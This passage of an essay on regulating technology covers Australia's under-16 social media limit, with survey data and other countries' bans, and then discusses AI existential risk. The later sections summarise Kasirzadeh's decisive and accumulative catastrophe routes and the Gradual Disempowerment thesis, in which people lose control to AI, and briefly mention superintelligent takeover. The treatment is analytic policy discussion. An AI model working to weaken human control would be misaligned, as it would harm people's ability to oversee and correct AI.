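Schneier and Sanders think society's biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated. They trace the damage to advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly, and expect the same pressures to shape AI. An AI assistant that holds the details of a person's life would be even harder to leave than a social network. They stress that it is not too late for AI, because this time people know what harms to expect.

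Knowing about advertising and lock-in helps with chatbots, but it is less useful for predicting harms that have no counterpart on platforms. Schneier and Sanders also had the advantage of hindsight about social media. In 2010, many people celebrated the platforms, which soon helped protesters organize in the Arab uprisings. A regulator with the power to delay social networks could have deprived those protesters of a tool, and some governments would have used the power for that purpose.

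The law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat applies the medical principle "First, do no harm" to regulators. He argues that social media is too new and changes too quickly for anyone to predict the effects of regulation, though he accepts that antitrust, contract and tort law should apply. The Mercatus Center's *Protecting Children From Social Media Is More Nuanced Than It Seems* compares the present alarm with earlier panics over television, video games and books. ITIF adds that companies learned from their mistakes and improved content moderation and children's safety.

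They did learn, but Facebook hired most of its Burmese reviewers after the killings. Bhagwat's advice also works better for rules that are hard to undo than for a temporary experiment meant to find out what nobody can predict.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle, at least in the United States. According to The Nation, technology companies and some civil liberties groups believe that any limit on how platforms order content regulates speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that minors have a constitutional right to use social media. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, so an American age limit for social media passed in 2010 might not have survived either. Portability rules and a duty to hire reviewers would have restricted speech much less.

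### Age limits fifteen years later

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, eSafety, is working with academic partners led by Stanford University's Social Media Lab to follow families for two years.

For the three-month results, researchers resurveyed 1,021 of the 4,121 families in the first survey and based their main analysis on 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. The table combines figures from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) with the rates of actual use that 정 and 신 report from the same evaluation.

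| Measure | Before the limit | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who use a restricted platform | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what others allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
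| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell much less than account ownership because children can watch videos without an account or borrow someone else's. Daily use fell only from roughly 60 to 58 percent, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban*. Among children who kept an account, about half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being.

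An independent study of 408 adolescents had similar results. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16. The older group is a rough comparison, so the ban may have prevented an increase among the younger group, but the sample is too small to say much more.

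Beliefs about whether other children use the platforms changed more than behaviour did, which may matter for lock-in. In the school example, a pupil's decision depends on how many others they think use the app. If the belief that everyone is on the platforms keeps weakening, better age checks could have a larger effect later. But four in five children still use the platforms, so most of them have a reason to stay.

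The number of accounts removed can also overstate the fall in the number of children who have one. Platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March 2026, according to Social Media Today. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of 10.3 percentage points in ownership means about 200,000 fewer children with an account. The two numbers can differ this much because many children have several accounts, some of the deleted ones were probably dormant, and a child can open a new one.

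The government blames the platforms. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that the communications minister expects legal action against five of them, and that the government has doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million. The law has also been challenged in the High Court, where government lawyers defended it in November 2026 as a modest measure with a limited effect on political communication (Farley, 2026, *Australia’s Under-16 Social Media Ban Challenged in Court as Government Defends Restrictions*).

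Other countries followed before there was much evidence from Australia:

- The United Arab Emirates announced restrictions for under-15s in June 2026, as Tusing (2026), in *UAE bans social media for under-15s*, reports.
- Turkey's law for under-15s was due to take effect on 1 November, according to Babel's *Turkey has published a law*.
- Greece will bar under-15s from 1 January 2027, without exceptions for parental consent or existing accounts, and Britain plans a limit of 16 from that spring, according to TechRadar's *Greece passes under-15 social media ban*.
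- Denmark has drafted a limit of 15 that would start in July 2027, according to Mondaq's *New Age Limit Of 15 For Certain Social Media Platforms* (2026).
- Andorra approved a limit of 16 in November, as Biometric Update's *Andorra sets 16 years as minimum age* (2026) reports.

France's Constitutional Council rejected a social media ban for under-15s in August 2026 because it interfered too much with freedom of communication. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Polsko chce zakázat sociální sítě dětem do 15 let* (2026), the ban had no exception for parental consent. The European Commission has since proposed a graduated system in which children could have no account before 13, a limited account under parental control at 13 and 14, and an independent account from 15.

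Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that governments generally prefer safer design to a full ban. Australia is moving in that direction too, with a law passed on 25 November that makes platforms let users switch off personalized recommendations and holds them directly responsible for protecting minors from several kinds of content, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Australie : une loi impose la désactivation des algorithmes personnalisés* (2026). Unlike an age limit, these rules can help children who remain on the platforms.

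Scientists still disagree about how much social media affects young people's mental health. In the World Happiness Report (2026), Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch conclude that social media is unsafe for adolescents, but concede that current studies cannot settle on their own what caused trends that began over a decade ago. In a 2019 analysis, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. The average effect could be small even if a minority are seriously harmed. Some harms are also easier to establish than a change in depression rates. According to NYU Stern, Haidt and Rausch cite internal Meta research suggesting that 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 receive unwanted sexual advances every week. A government could act on that figure without knowing what caused the wider trends.

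### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some AI harms may also build up until people can no longer undo them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Decisive* risks come from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. *Accumulative* risks come from smaller, diffuse harms that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

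Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes the accumulative route in steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, none of them an existential threat.
2. Each disruption spreads through the parts of society connected to it, such as financial markets or the news media.
3. Disruptions from different sources meet and make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so new disruptions are more likely to add to the instability.
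5. A triggering event, which a healthier society could have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and fake evidence has destroyed trust in the news. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people do not believe official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

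In the decisive version of an AI catastrophe, one system causes the damage and its influence reaches nearly everywhere, so disruption spreads unchecked in one direction. In the accumulative version, the damage has many causes, and society may partly recover several times along the way.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how quickly a crisis can spread, but supply chains and governments recovered, so it gives only limited support to the idea of a permanent collapse.

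Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. She sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, but admits that researchers still have to model the feedback and check the models against historical data and experiments. They also don't know which early signs would show that society was near a threshold.

A small model, invented here for illustration, shows why those signs are hard to read. Let X be the stress on a society, and let AI add a amount of new stress each year. Society repairs some of the stress, but repairs less efficiently as stress approaches a level of 100:

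yearly change in X = a − 0.2X(1 − X/100).

Repair peaks at 5 units a year, when X is 50. If a is below 5, stress settles at a stable level, but a large enough shock pushes it past the point where repair can keep up. The last column gives the time society needs to undo about two-thirds of a small shock.

| New stress per year (a) | Level at which stress settles | Shock that causes collapse | Recovery time after a small shock |
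|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 63 | 8 years |
| 4 | 28 | 45 | 11 years |
| 4.8 | 40 | 20 | 25 years |
| 5.1 | Never settles | None needed | No recovery |

Between the first row and the third, visible stress roughly doubles, while the shock needed for collapse falls by more than two-thirds. Someone who watched only the level of stress would underestimate the danger. Recovery time is a better warning because it lengthens sharply near the threshold. But a real society has no single measure of stress, and nobody knows the right values for the equation.

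### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any attack or sudden collapse. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to serve people even when nobody forces them to.

If AI could do people's work more cheaply, a company that replaced its staff would gain an advantage, and its rivals would have to follow. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people's influence in others, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to influence politics. Eventually people might want to reverse the change but lack the power to do so.

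Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because governments funded by oil instead of taxes often give citizens less say. Norway is an exception, but its democracy was well established before it found oil. Much therefore depends on whether institutions built when governments needed their citizens would survive once that need ended.

Critics reply that if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, they would help people notice the danger and resist it. People can also hold power without working. For example, pensioners vote, and citizens could own shares in AI companies or tax them. On this view, disempowerment is likely only if AI systems fail to follow instructions or a small group seizes control of them, and both of these risks are more familiar.

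Good advice would help people see the problem, but the pupils in the school example see theirs too, and still none of them leaves on their own. If every company gains by replacing its workers whatever the others do, an honest AI adviser would tell each one to go ahead. The critics' case for taxes and laws is stronger, because these can change everyone's incentives at once, as long as voters act while governments still depend on them.

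### What counting can do

Statistics are much more useful for gradual harms than for sudden disasters. Suppose people's ability to do some task without AI falls by half a percentage point a year, and each yearly survey has a standard error of one point. Eight surveys would probably be enough to distinguish the decline from chance, by which time it would total 3.5 points.

Researchers also have to find out what caused a decline, so they need people who have not yet adopted the technology to compare with users. Such people are easier to find early on, which is another argument for staged adoption. Researchers also need data from the companies. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that access to raw data is often the only way to see slow harms to society, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

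Fines and damages fit gradual harms less well. *Regulation Works* (The Third Bit, 2026) points out that no single tank of leaded petrol caused a measurable injury and nobody can blame one cigarette for a particular cancer, so those responsible escaped laws that required a direct cause.

Suppose chatbots raise the yearly rate of depression among 100 million users from 10 to 10.5 percent. They would cause 500,000 extra cases a year, but only one in 21 depressed users would be ill because of them. A court that asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused a particular user's illness would reject nearly every claim. Individual lawsuits can succeed when there is other evidence about the plaintiff, as they did in jury trials against platforms in March 2026, but they would miss most of this harm. A regulator could instead base a fine on the total number of extra cases.

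Gradual harm from AI leaves no content to take down, and laws about catastrophes contain no trigger for halting it. SB 53 counts deaths and damage from "a single incident", so it would cover the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario but not the years of decline that made it fatal. She recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. Such a network would detect more than any single agency, but somebody would still need the authority to act when every sector looked only slightly worse.

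### What a rule would have to watch

A rule for slow, irreversible change has to measure how much ability people still have to turn back. The harm done so far can be small while that ability disappears. Useful measures would include:

- whether hospitals, banks and power companies can work for a few days without their AI systems, which they could test in drills;
- how long those services take to recover after a failure, and whether the time is growing;
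- how many users could move to another provider without losing their data or contacts;
- how much of national income and tax revenue still comes from people's work;
- how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation, and whether they still have the skill to do so.

Because no single event will prompt action, lawmakers would have to decide beforehand which drill results trigger a response. They might require a pause in new installations once a certain share of hospitals fail the drill. Companies could train for the drill without becoming less dependent, so inspectors should sometimes arrive unannounced.

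The trigger must also allow for delay. Suppose that recovery becomes impracticable once half of all hospitals cannot manage without AI, because too few trained staff remain. If that share rises by 5 percentage points a year and the authorities take three years to act, they have to start at

50 − 5 × 3 = 35 percent.

Three years is a reasonable estimate, since Australia passed its age-limit law in 2024 and the regulator was still preparing its first cases against the five platforms in October 2026. The 50 percent figure is much less certain, because nobody has measured such a threshold and Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work. That uncertainty is a reason to begin somewhat earlier.

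If the share rose by 20 points a year, the formula would put the trigger at minus 10 percent. The share would reach 50 percent in two and a half years, so a regulator that waited until the first hospital could not manage without AI would be half a year too late, unless it could also slow adoption. Capping the rise at 5 points a year would make the 35 percent trigger workable again.
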